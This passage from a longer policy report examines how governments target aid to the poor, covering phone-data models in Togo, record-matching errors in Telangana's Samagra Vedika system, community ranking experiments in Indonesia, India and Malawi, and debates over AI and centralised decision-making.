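Another approach is to use records that people create without filling in a form. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to poor people quickly but had no register of household incomes. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government expanded its Novissi programme into rural areas. Satellite images and survey data helped to identify the poorest districts. There, a model estimated each applicant's poverty from phone company records, such as patterns of calls and mobile money payments. The researchers had trained the model on survey answers from several thousand phone users, linked to those users' phone records.

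The phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with the geographic options the government was considering, but increased them by 9% to 35% compared with methods that would have needed a full register of households. The first comparison was more relevant to the government's decision because Togo had no such register and could not easily build one during a pandemic.

The phone model also had an easier task than Kenya's formula. Novissi used the model to decide who should get a payment, so it mainly needed to rank people correctly. Pulling every estimate towards the average does not change the ranking, so it would have done little damage in Togo, whereas in Kenya it directly raises the premiums of the poor. Random errors still put some people in the wrong place in the ranking, and a poor person near the cut-off could lose the whole payment.

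The researchers also judged the rural programme against an imperfect standard. They could not measure consumption properly in a telephone survey, so they used a means-test score based on household traits. Refusing a family that looked richer than it was could therefore count as correct.

Later work suggests that phone records are more useful alongside a questionnaire than in place of one. *Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2023) found that phone records in Afghanistan identified very poor households almost as well as survey measures of consumption or assets did. Combining phone and survey data worked better than using either alone. This may be because a phone bill reflects changes in a family's finances that its roof does not. For a country like Kenya, which already has a questionnaire, adding phone records could raise R², though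 people might object to the state examining their calls to charge them more.

Phone records also omit people without phones, and when relatives share a SIM card, the model may treat several people's habits as one person's. Both problems are more common among the poorest people, so a model can perform well among phone users and still miss many of those in greatest need. Novissi also required applicants to have a voter card and register by phone, which excluded some people before the model made any estimates.

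## Matching people across government records

A government can use records it already holds to check what a household owns, instead of estimating this from a form. If the vehicle registry lists a car, officials can refuse the owner's family subsidised food. But first they have to know that the person in the registry is the person who applied. Record matching, also called entity resolution, is software that decides whether entries in different databases refer to the same person.

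The Indian state of Telangana introduced a record-matching system called Samagra Vedika in 2016 and now uses it to check claims for food, pensions and other help. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) names a private company, Posidex Technologies, as the supplier of the matching software.

### How software links two records

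Neither the state nor the company has released the code, but Amnesty International describes the usual steps:

1. The software cleans the data, for example by putting names, dates and addresses into a common format.
2. It sorts the records into groups that are likely to contain matches, and compares only records in the same group. Telangana had more than 380 million records, or about 72 quadrillion possible pairs.
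3. A model compares the details in each pair and gives the pair a score for how likely the two records are to belong to one person.
4. Pairs that score above a chosen threshold count as matches.
5. The software gathers the matching records into a single profile.

Samagra Vedika seems to compare names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names, though only names and addresses appear in every database. It then checks the resulting profile against each scheme's rules. A family cannot have a food card if it owns a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, if anyone in it has a regular job, or if its income is above a limit. A family can therefore lose its food card because of one wrong link between records.

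The software has to accept approximate matches because names are spelled inconsistently. A rule that required identical entries would treat "N Radha Murali Krishna" and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" as two people. Addresses are also unreliable, because tenants move and a house in an informal settlement may have no number.

Accepting inexact matches is risky when many people share a name. Suppose one adult in 5,000 has a certain name and the vehicle registry lists a million car owners. About 200 of them will have that name. Requiring the same year of birth (one in 50) leaves about four, and also requiring the same neighbourhood (one in 100) leaves an average of 0.04, so agreement on all three details is strong evidence that two records belong to the same person. Now suppose the software accepts similar spellings, which match ten times as many people. It also accepts birth years up to two years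 apart, because older people may be unsure of their age. If the address is missing, about 200 car owners will match.

### Fixed surnames

Names work well in a village, where everyone knows which Ali is which. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* describes how states imposed fixed surnames so that tax collectors and recruiting officers could follow a family from one list to the next. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered officials to hand out surnames from an alphabetical catalogue. In some towns, nearly everyone got a surname beginning with the same letter.

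Names in Telangana only partly fit this pattern. Telugu speakers usually put the family name first and often shorten it to an initial, like the N in the example above. Many Muslims in Hyderabad, the state capital, use no family name. Syed is a title for people who trace their descent from the Prophet Muhammad, and Ali is one of the most common Muslim names.

Identity numbers are the modern version of the imposed surname. *Samagra Kutumba Survey* (Sharma, Rao and Murty, 2016) describes how Telangana recorded 105 facts about 36 million people and used a nine-character number as the key to each entry. India's central government issues Aadhaar numbers tied to people's fingerprints and irises. Such a number makes matching easy if every database includes it and clerks copied it correctly. Where it is missing, the software has to match people by name instead.

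### How many flags are false

Even a very accurate system can wrongly flag many people when most of those it checks are eligible. Suppose a state checks 10 million households, of which 2% are ineligible. If the system finds 90% of the ineligible households and wrongly flags 0.5% of the eligible ones, it will wrongly flag 49,000 households.

- Of the 200,000 ineligible households, it flags 180,000.
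- Of the 9.8 million eligible households, it flags 49,000.

So 49,000 of the 229,000 flags, or about one in five, are false. An official who knows that the system is right about 99.5% of eligible families may find this hard to believe. The share of false flags depends heavily on how many households are ineligible to begin with:

| Share of households ineligible | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
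|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45,000 | 49,750 | 53% |
| 2% | 180,000 | 49,000 | 21% |
| 7% | 630,000 | 46,500 | 7% |

The last row is plausible. According to CAG's *Performance Audit of Direct Benefit Transfer Scheme ‘Aasara Pensions in Telangana’*, a report by India's national auditor, 32 of 480 pensioners surveyed in Telangana (7%) were ineligible by their own account. Others may not have disclosed that they were ineligible.

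The table also shows that false flags make up a larger share of all flags as a clean-up succeeds. If the state in the main example removed the 180,000 ineligible households it had found, 20,000 would remain. A new, equally accurate check would find 18,000 of them and again wrongly flag about 49,000 eligible households, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be false.

### A rickshaw puller taken for a car owner

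Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation first published by Al Jazeera, describes how Bismillah Bee lost her subsidised food. Bee is a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. The state cancelled her food subsidy card in 2016. She applied for a new one and waited more than four years, until officials rejected her application in 2021 on the grounds that her husband owned a car.

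Her husband, Syed Ali, was a rickshaw puller who was dying of cancer. Samagra Vedika had matched him with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The names differ only by the middle word, and matching software often has to overlook a missing middle name to link two records of the same person. Without the code, outsiders can't tell how much weight the system gave to the name or whether it had other details to compare.

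With help from ASEEM, a local charity, Bee found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials accepted that the software had made a mistake, but then told her that her family's income was too high, which was also untrue. Her card had entitled the family to as much as 12 kg of rice a month at one rupee per kilogram, when the market price was about 40, so they lost up to 468 rupees a month.

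Officials also rejected Maher Bee's family for owning a car. Polio had paralysed her husband's left leg, and he could not drive. In November 2023 the state's High Court declared her eligible for a card, but only when the government next issued new ones.

### Cancellations with other causes

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. These decisions cannot all be attributed to record matching, because Samagra Vedika did not exist for the first two years of that period and began in the food scheme only as a pilot. Even Bismillah Bee's case is only partly clear, because officials gave the car as the reason for rejecting her in 2021, not for cancelling her card in 2016.

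| Figure | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|
| 1.86 million cards cancelled, 2014–2019 | Mixed, with no published breakdown |
| Nearly 100,000 cards cancelled in Hyderabad | Officials went from door to door |
| About ten families named in a court petition | Reporters visited three and confirmed that the system had wrongly tagged them |

The Hyderabad figure comes from Etemaad Daily's *One lakh bogus ration cards cancelled in Hyderabad*, which reports that 10,000 of the cancelled cards belonged to government officials and staff. Many of the cancellations were evidently justified.

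Even the total number of cancellations is uncertain. Deccan Chronicle's *SM messages spark e-KYC panic* cites official records, released under India's right-to-information law, showing only 411,306 cancellations since Telangana became a state in 2014. The two totals may cover different things, but the state has not reconciled them.

Some poor families lack a ration card for reasons unrelated to software. Naregal (2025), in *Frozen in Place*, points out that the central government still uses the 2011 census to cap the number of people entitled to subsidised grain, so the cap ignores population growth since then. Better matching would help a family mistaken for car owners, but not an equally hungry family excluded by the cap.

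### What verification found

The activist S. Q. Masood, who works with ASEEM, petitioned India's Supreme Court over the cancellation of 1.9 million cards. In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), the court ordered the state to carry out field checks on every card it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016, and to consider cardholders' appeals without undue delay.

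Masood's lawyer blamed an algorithm and wrong Aadhaar entries, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*, but the order does not mention an algorithm. The judges had heard that the state considered 17 criteria before cancelling a card, and the state's lawyer called the cancellations part of a nationwide exercise.

The state received 491,899 applications for verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. Pulitzer Center treats that percentage as the minimum share of cards that the state wrongly cancelled. The true share could be lower, because people who knew they were ineligible had little reason to apply, and some families may have become poorer since losing their cards. It could also be higher, because eligible families may have moved away or never heard about the review,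 and because officials could reject people like Bismillah Bee on new and mistaken grounds.

The verification figures show that thousands of eligible families had gone without subsidised food, many of them probably for years, but not how many of the 15,471 families had lost their cards through a false match.

Parasa (2024), checking a rumour about new cancellations, reports that the state cancelled 95,040 cards in Medchal district in 2016. She also cites a newspaper's figure of about 983 cards restored after verification. If both figures refer to the same district, the state reversed only about 1% of the cancellations there.

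### The state's case and Amnesty's attempted audit

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's information technology department, defended Samagra Vedika by saying that earlier in-person checks had been "opaque and misused and led to corruption". This is a serious argument, because officials elsewhere in India had diverted subsidies to people who were not entitled to them, and having to bribe an inspector leaves a household no better off than losing its card to a false match.

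The state also points to the money it has saved, and Posidex advertises savings of "a few hundred crores" a year, or several billion rupees. But cancelling a card saves the same amount whether it belonged to an ineligible businessman or an eligible garlic peeler. In the example of 10 million households, about a fifth of the apparent savings would come from denying food to eligible families.

The state's accuracy figures are hard to interpret. In a 2019 speech quoted by HuffPost India (2020), Ranjan said that he could trace a person's "entire digital footprint" from a name with about 96% accuracy. In 2024 he told South First (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*) that the system filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. Taken literally, the 2024 figures are the share of ineligible applicants that the system catches. In the example, raising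 that share from 84% to 95% would lower the proportion of flags that are false only from 23% to 21%, and 49,000 families would still be wrongly flagged.

The government has also said that it links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of "all cases". If "cases" means flags, that is a fairly good record. If it means households checked, a 5% error rate would produce 490,000 false flags in the example, far more than the 180,000 correct ones.

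The government has said that the software "never misses the right match" and also produces very few false ones. Amnesty International explains why it cannot do both. With any given model and data, lowering the threshold for a match catches more true matches but risks more false ones, and raising it does the opposite. Developers often choose the threshold by assigning a penalty to each kind of error. If they penalised missing a car owner but not causing a family to lose its food, the threshold with the lowest total penalty would flag everybody.

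Amnesty argues that paying for such a system puts a government under pressure to find enough fraud to justify the cost. The evidence for this is indirect. In a presentation to the World Bank, Telangana listed savings first and mentioned false accusations much later.

Amnesty could not measure the error rate. It spent a year planning to send invented records to EntityMatch, Posidex's general-purpose product, and count the mistakes, but the software cost too much. The test would not have covered Telangana's own settings. The state had already refused reporters' requests for the source code, saying the company had rights over it.

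### Living people recorded as dead in Haryana

In the northern state of Haryana, a database called Family ID combines government records to decide who qualifies for help. It listed 102-year-old Dhuli Chand as dead, and his pension stopped. In September 2022 he put on wedding clothes and rode in a procession with a band to show officials that he was alive. *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, by the Reporters' Collective, also describes a nine-year-old girl whose record listed an income of 600,000 rupees a year.

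Haryana's chief minister admitted that 44,050 of 63,353 pensioners removed through Family ID, about 70%, were eligible. That is far higher than Telangana's 7.5%, though the two reviews may have selected their cases differently. Some of the errors may also have come from data entry rather than false matches, since a clerk who types an extra zero in a poor family's income can make it appear rich.

### New cards since 2025

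Telangana's present government, which took office in December 2023, has expanded the ration card rolls. It added about 1.7 million names to existing cards between February and May 2025 (Siasat Daily, *Telangana adds 17 lakh new names to ration cards after 8 years*, 2025). In July it began distributing more than 560,000 new cards (South First, *‘No bribes, no brokers’*, 2025).

The government has also put more emphasis on visits. When just over 1% of the state's cards came under suspicion in May 2025, the responsible minister told officials to verify them in person where necessary and promised that no genuine beneficiary would lose out (UNI, 2025). In August 2026 the state launched cards with QR codes for 10.5 million families (Hindustan Times, *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families*, 2026). The codes can help officials check that a card is genuine, but not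 which person named Syed Ali owns a car.

Cancellations continue elsewhere. Rozana Spokesman's *India Cancels 41 Lakh Fake Ration Cards in 2025* puts the number of cards cancelled nationally in 2025 at more than 4.1 million, about a third of them in Haryana. In December 2024 the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution told parliament that it had no data on how many cards states had cancelled because of electronic identity checks. It had advised states to verify cases properly, including in the field.

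### What the neighbours knew

Any neighbour could have told an official that Syed Ali pulled a rickshaw and had no car. This was the kind of local knowledge Hayek described, and an official could have collected it in one visit, but none came. "If the officials came to my house, perhaps they would also see that," Bee told reporters. The vehicle registry correctly listed Syed Hyder Ali as the car's owner, but the software wrongly linked two records. More records of the same sort would have given it more chances to make a similar error.

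A ration dealer knows who collects food each month, who has moved away and who has died. But dealers may have reasons to lie. Maher Bee buys subsidised rice from dealers who divert it and sell it at more than three times the official price. A dealer who does this profits from every dead customer still on the list. Dealers may also know less than they used to, because cardholders can now use any ration shop. When Telangana gave out three months' rice in April 2026, about 4.2 million cardholders went to a shop other than their own.

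Officials had several reasons to believe the database instead. Some told The Reporters' Collective that "people lie and hide their wealth" and that the algorithm finds what they hide. On that view, a bare room is not evidence of poverty, because someone hiding a car would show an inspector the same room. Bee could refute the charge of hiding a car only by finding its real owner.

The rules in Telangana also made it easier for officials to accept Samagra Vedika's results than to overrule them, because only overruling required reasons and evidence. An official who wrongly overruled a result could be suspected of taking a bribe, while one who accepted a false match could blame the computer.

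Even written testimony from local people did not always help. In the Haryana village of Chhichhrana, at least six families lost pensions because of errors in Family ID. The village head and a notary signed affidavits that the pensioners were alive and did not have the incomes recorded in the database. The families still went without their pensions for six months.

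## Community judgement compared with statistical prediction

Bismillah Bee's neighbours knew that her husband had no car, but one case does not show that neighbours generally know more than a database, or that officials could get them to report what they know honestly. Economists have tested both ideas in Indonesia, India and Malawi.

### Index cards on a string

In late 2008 Indonesia's government let researchers vary how it chose the recipients of a cash payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), a little more than a labourer's daily wage. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) describes the experiment, which covered 640 villages and urban neighbourhoods with an average of 54 households each.

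In a random third of the villages, officials used a proxy means test, much like Kenya's, with 49 indicators and a separate formula for each district. The formulas had an average R² of 0.48.

In another third, residents ranked one another at a meeting. A facilitator hung up a string, with one end labelled "poorest" and the other "most well-off", and drew cards with the households' names in random order. He asked which of the first two households was better off and put their cards on the string, then asked where each new card belonged. The households ranked poorest received the money, up to a quota. Neither the residents nor the facilitator knew the quota during the meeting, so nobody could tell how low a friend had to rank to be paid.

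The remaining villages used a hybrid method. Residents ranked everyone, and officials then applied the formula to the lowest-ranked households, checking one and a half times the quota.

The researchers judged the results against consumption data that a survey company had collected from a sample of households in each village before the villagers heard of the payment. A household counted as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices.

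| | Formula | Meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly classed | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Very poor households missed | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Middle-income households paid by mistake | 23% | 30% | 28% |
| Correlation with consumption ranking | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
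| Village heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Cost per village, including residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

The formula did better on consumption, but only by three percentage points, and the evidence for that difference is fairly weak. Most of the extra mistakes at the meetings concerned households close to the poverty line. Alatas and colleagues estimated that a programme paying 100,000 rupiah a month would reduce the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with either of the other methods. The half-point difference could easily be due to chance.

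The experiment limited the formula by fixing each village's quota in advance under all three methods. The researchers did this because people at a village meeting can identify the poorest among them but cannot tell whether the whole village is poor. If the formula could have compared households across villages, its lead would have been about six points.

### What villagers meant by "poor"

The judgements made at the meetings matched household consumption less closely than the formula did, but they matched people's views of their neighbours and of themselves much more closely. Either the villagers misjudged what other households consumed, or they were judging something other than consumption.

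Alatas and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. Before the experiment, they had privately asked residents to rank a few other households. Among households with the same formula score, those that consumed more tended to rank higher, with a difference of ten percentiles in consumption corresponding to 1.3 percentiles in rank. So neighbours knew something about consumption that the form did not capture, although the effect was small.

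Among households with equal consumption per person, residents ranked those headed by widows about ten percentiles poorer. They ranked families related to village leaders about nine percentiles richer, perhaps because such families can get help in a bad year. They also ranked large families as richer, which makes sense if sharing a house and a stove saves money. They ranked households that spent a lot on tobacco and alcohol as slightly poorer, so residents do not seem to have been punishing such spending.

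A widow who eats as well as her neighbours this month may be living on her savings. A ministry that defines poverty as low consumption would count paying her as an error, but her neighbours may have a better idea of how she will manage next year. The definition also affects how AI models score. A developer who trains and tests a model on consumption surveys will count the villagers' judgement that she is poor as a mistake.

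Villagers clearly preferred the meetings to the formula. The meetings led to 60% fewer complaints, and village heads were more willing to hand out the money in public. This matters in Indonesia, where more than 2,000 village officials had refused to take part in an earlier national cash programme because of anger over who was on the list.

### Favouritism, tiredness and strangers

To test the usual objection to local selection, that powerful people will help their friends, the researchers limited attendance to at most seven people, chosen by the village head, in half the villages that held meetings. The error rate in these villages hardly differed from the rate where everyone could attend. Where meetings were open to everyone, leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to get the money than under the formula, whatever their consumption.

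That is reassuring, but the payment was small and came only once. A monthly pension would give leaders a much stronger reason to cheat, and Alatas and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn to manipulate the meetings over time.

Tiredness may have been a bigger problem. Ranking took an hour and 40 minutes on average, and a village of 75 households would need at least 363 comparisons. Because the cards came up in random order, the researchers could compare early decisions with late ones. The first household was 5.6 percentage points less likely to be wrongly classed than the last, though this difference could be due to chance. The meetings did slightly better than the formula at the start and considerably worse by the end, when more of the richer households ended up on the list. Splitting the ranking between two evenings might therefore make it more accurate.

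Neighbours also cannot rank people they do not know. At one meeting, residents could not place 19 of the 67 households, all in the same boarding house, and the facilitator had to visit them afterwards. Only two of the 431 villages that held meetings needed such visits. Relative to the formula, the meetings did no worse in towns than in the countryside. The meetings ranked ethnic minorities about five percentiles poorer than other households with the same consumption, which if anything favoured them. However, each meeting started from a complete list of households that a survey company had just compiled. Without such a list, residents could leave out a migrant family by not thinking of them.

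### Predicting which businesses would grow

The Indonesian study compared villagers' judgements with a fact about the present, whereas *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) tested whether people in India could predict how their neighbours would use money they had not yet received. The study covered 1,345 households in nine neighbourhoods on the edge of Amravati, a city in Maharashtra, according to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*. Owners of very small businesses ranked their peers, and the researchers then gave $100 grants to a random third of the owners.

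The right answer here was the return on capital, the extra profit a grant causes. Nobody can observe this for one person, because the same shopkeeper cannot both receive the grant and go without it. Researchers instead measured it for groups by comparing owners who won a grant with those who did not, separately among the owners whom peers had ranked in the top third and among the rest.

On average, a $100 grant raised monthly profits by $9.40, or 9.4% of its value. The estimate for owners in the top third was between $24 and $30, which implies that the other two thirds gained an average of about $2 or less. This fits an earlier version by Hussam and colleagues (2020), in which the returns of the middle and bottom thirds could not be distinguished from zero.

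VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* reports that using community rankings to choose recipients would have more than tripled the growth the grants produced. The published returns imply a factor of between 2.6 and 3.2. Either would be a large improvement on choosing recipients by lottery, but a lender deciding whether to ask the neighbours would also want to know how well it could predict returns from information it can record on a form, such as an owner's age, schooling and current sales.

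Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, re-ran the analysis and reproduced the main findings, apart from one minor coding error.

### Getting people to rank honestly

The rankings were less reliable when money depended on them. The researchers told half the respondents that their answers would influence who got a grant, and these respondents favoured their friends and relatives. This is a problem for anyone planning to use local knowledge, because a real programme would use the rankings to allocate benefits.

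*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* tested two fairly simple remedies for favouritism in community rankings, and both helped. In one, people gave their rankings where others could hear them, so anyone who ranked a weak relative first had to do so in front of people who knew that relative. In the other, the researchers paid a small bonus for rankings that agreed with those of the rest of the group.

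A small bonus can encourage honest rankings even when the grant is large, because one person's ranking usually has little influence. Suppose a woman can raise her brother's chance of a $100 grant by two percentage points if she ranks him first. That is worth $2 to him on average. If she would lose a $3 bonus by contradicting everyone else, she is better off ranking honestly, even if she values his money as much as her own.

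However, if she alone knows that a neighbour has just lost his biggest customer, an honest ranking will differ from the others and cost her $3. By rewarding agreement, the bonus therefore discourages people from reporting the newest and least widely known facts, the ones Hayek cared most about. It also does not prevent a group from agreeing on the same lie. People speaking in public may not want to rank a moneylender's son last while the moneylender is listening.

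The Indonesian hybrid used inspection instead. Facilitators announced at the start that officials would check the lowest-ranked households, which should have discouraged people from ranking rich friends at the bottom. The hybrid was no more accurate than the ordinary meetings, probably because there was little favouritism to prevent, and it made the results less popular.

### Malawi's chiefs and fertiliser

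Public rankings and bonuses for agreement are of little use when one person decides alone. In *Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting*, Basurto, Dupas and Robinson (2020) studied two large subsidy programmes in Malawi, one for farm inputs such as fertiliser and one for food. The government asked traditional chiefs to give the subsidies to needy households. The researchers used repeated surveys of the same households to see whom the chiefs chose.

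Some chiefs favoured their relatives, but this had only a limited effect on how well the subsidies reached the poor. Chiefs also tended to give farm inputs to households that would get higher returns from them. Some of these choices were errors given the official aim of helping the needy, but the chiefs did better on food production than a rule that strictly chose the poorest.

A poor family might not object if fertiliser goes to a more productive farm instead of theirs. Suppose that a bag would add 300 kg of maize on that farm and 100 kg on the family's own. If the other farmer gets the bag and gives the family 120 kg, both end up with more maize than if the family had used it.

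This depends on the better farmer sharing. Basurto and colleagues found that chiefs favoured productive farmers mainly in villages where households shared more than usual, so the chiefs may have expected them to share. A central database of assets and incomes would probably not record who gives maize to whom after the harvest. But the study does not show that every poor family got its share, and a family on bad terms with its neighbours might have done better under a strict rule.

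### Kenya's county lists

Local selection can go much worse in ordinary administration than in these experiments. From 2020 to 2022, Kenya's government tried to give a million poor households free health cover under the insurance scheme that the Social Health Authority later replaced. For *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (2026), Maritim, Mbau and colleagues interviewed 23 people involved and discussed the findings with 57 people at a workshop.

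The national plan was to use a proxy means test backed by community checks. But the test was not ready everywhere, the ministry that held the data was slow to share them, and county governments insisted on choosing the households themselves. Politicians also wanted credit for handing out free cover. So the national government gave each county a quota and let it pick its own method. Some counties used community rankings, and others used a local version of the means test. Village elders, chiefs and health volunteers did much of the work.

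Standards varied from one county to the next. One interviewee said that the same person could count as poor in Nyeri but not in Uasin Gishu. That might be reasonable if Nyeri's residents had a different idea of poverty, as the Indonesian villagers did, but much of the variation had less respectable causes:

- Under pressure to fill quotas, some staff stopped visiting homes and registered people in markets, including people who already had insurance.
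- One official had a quota of 28,000 and found only 18,000.
- For the second round, counties received the request on 21 December and had 24 hours to submit their lists.
- Health volunteers were unsure who qualified and often worked on paper.

The counties submitted 1,509,037 households, and the national insurer registered 882,291. It rejected many of the others because they were duplicates, were already insured, or had details that did not match the civil register. It gave the counties little explanation, so they could not correct mistakes or tell families their status. Only 382,000 registrations reached the biometric stage, which people had to complete to use their cover easily. The insurer often registered the head of a household but not the spouse or children.

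Some people did not want to be on the list. "The world need not know that I am a poor person," one interviewee said. Ranking neighbours in public makes this exposure worse, whereas a form filled in at home mostly avoids it.

Maritim and colleagues did not measure consumption, so they cannot say how many households the counties misjudged. The Kenyan programme is also not a fair test of community ranking, because few communities can have done it properly in 24 hours. Central selection had not done well either. In an earlier Kenyan programme, a national ministry chose the beneficiaries, and about 65% of them came from the wealthiest groups.

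County officials had little faith in the means test that followed. One said poverty "is social, it is not mathematical". Others expected people to learn which answers produce the lowest premium, and pointed out that the poorest often have no phone and cannot afford to miss a day's work for an assessment. There is also a practical reason to involve the counties. They now have to help pay for poor households' cover, and one interviewee expected governors to refuse to pay if somebody else had drawn up the list.

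### The case for central control

The field experiments suggest that officials can collect at least some local knowledge with index cards and an evening's conversation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI will let a central organisation acquire most of what local people know, including tacit knowledge, and that this will favour central control.

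The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what the neighbourhood likes, and she tries harder if she can keep more of the resulting profit. Let v be the value of a little more effort when a manager and headquarters work together and have one café between them. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies v by λ. If the manager owns her café, she could walk away and still realise a share α of v alone.

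The model divides profits by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each person the average of what they add over all the orders in which the group could form. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for extra effort is

headquarters owns the cafés: λv/6

managers own the cafés: v/6 + αv/2

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it is the owner, so central ownership is better overall under this condition. If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), coordination would have to increase the value of her effort by more than 60% to meet it.

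Now suppose that only the managers know their customers. When headquarters deals with one manager, the other café is useless to them without the other manager's knowledge. Coordination then adds nothing, and the comparison is between v/6 and v/6 + αv/2. The managers should own the cafés, as Hayek concluded. But if AI can turn the managers' knowledge into records that headquarters can own, λ re-enters the comparison and central ownership may again be better.

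Headquarters must also be able to handle all this information. With N similar cafés, of which it can process K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can process 50 of them, but only 1.2 if it can process all 100. More capable AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can process, and so makes central control easier to justify.

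As evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to companies that centralised with much older technology. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These examples show that some local decisions were easier to standardise than shop managers might have thought. But the cookie shops already had records of their sales, while nobody had recorded which widow in an Indonesian village was close to ruin.

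Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some limits on AI will remain for a while. People still have an advantage in rare cases with little data and in judgements that depend on touch or on reading a face, and laws may require a human decision. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

### Replies to the argument

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts that AI may move tacit knowledge to the centre but points out that such knowledge can also move outwards. For example, a café chain's headquarters has skills in marketing and supply that the owner of a single café lacks. If AI gives the owner those skills, she may no longer need the chain.

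AI is used in poor countries both to support local decisions and to make decisions centrally. A farming chatbot gives the farmer agronomists' knowledge and leaves the decision with her. Kenya's premium formula and Telangana's record matching give central authorities facts about households, and those authorities then decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument applies much better to the second kind of use. The same advances in AI could strengthen both, so technology alone will not determine who has control.

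Another objection is that recording local knowledge takes work. The blogger cpwalker, who works on AI for lawyers, complains in *Context Engineering* that the model treats knowledge as either held only in someone's head or fully available to headquarters. People have to choose what to record, leave out what would mislead, and keep the rest up to date. For example, a young company may have accepted risky contracts for years because it needed the business. An AI system trained on its files would learn that such terms are normal, unless a lawyer who remembered those years explained otherwise. Digital Green's experts did similar work when they corrected farming answers.

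This objection weakens if AI gets better at identifying missing information and asking for it. The remaining cost may also be modest. The Indonesian meetings cost $65 per village, less than half as much as sending officials door to door with a form, though this doesn't count residents' time.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes the more basic objection that somebody has to decide what to record before a model can learn anything. The Indonesian experiment illustrates this, because a consumption database leaves out much of what villagers meant by poverty, however many households it covers. But the essay sometimes treats knowledge as harder to collect than it is. One of its examples is a farmer who knows that the southeast corner of a field drains badly, which she could simply tell someone.

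The essay also argues that some knowledge does not exist until people act. Sony's surveys found no demand for a portable player that could not record, and the company learned that people wanted one only by selling the Walkman. The Indian grants were somewhat similar, since nobody could look up the return on a $100 grant before anyone had received it. Even so, peers predicted the returns quite well, so some knowledge about an untried investment must have existed beforehand.

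At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, agrees with Hayek. In a July 2026 report quoted by the Cafe Hayek blogger DBx (2026), the company described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" and said that a centralised intelligence would face the same difficulty as a central planner.

The field experiments suggest that better AI alone would not stop people from giving misleading answers when they have something to gain. The Indian business owners could express what they knew as a ranking, so their knowledge was not tacit for the purpose of the grants, but they changed their answers because money was at stake. A model that had access to every conversation in Amravati might avoid this problem for a time, but people who knew they were being monitored would have a reason to say misleading things there too.

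### Combining rankings with a model

Using both seems sensible, since neighbours know some things that a form misses, and a form is less easily influenced by personal ties. Maritim and colleagues recommend combining digital tools with community checks and mention models trained on phone records as a possible addition, but they tested neither. Few, if any, published field trials seem to have used community rankings as input to a machine-learning model.

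A rough calculation suggests that community rankings would be worth adding to Kenya's rural formula, which has an R² of about 0.46. If rankings could produce a second, equally accurate estimate of consumption, and the errors of the two estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the best weighted combination would have an R² of about 0.65. That is almost as high as the urban formula's, and poor rural households would be overcharged less. The improvement would be much smaller if the two methods mostly made the same mistakes, and nobody has measured how much their errors overlap in Kenya.

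Rankings would also make it harder for households to exaggerate their poverty, because everyone in a village can claim on a form to have no radio, but only one household can be ranked poorest. However, a ranking doesn't measure poverty in shillings, so officials would still need a survey to establish how poor each village was.

The order of the steps may matter too. In the disappointing Indonesian hybrid, the formula determined the final selection. Alatas and colleagues suggest trying the reverse, in which officials use the formula to draw up a list and residents then add very poor households that it missed.

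## Tests and safeguards for deployment

A health ministry, farm service or welfare office should find out whether an AI system improves on current practice before many people depend on it. It makes sense to begin with cheap tests that cannot hurt anyone, and to pay for more expensive ones only if the system passes.

| Step | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the comparator | Whether the system has to beat an expert, an overworked nurse or nothing | A survey of current practice |
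| Test on local cases | Gaps in knowledge, trouble with language, poor handling of incomplete information | Experts' time |
| Run the system unseen | Bad inputs, slow connections, cases nobody thought to write down | Reviewers, and visits or laboratory tests to establish the truth |
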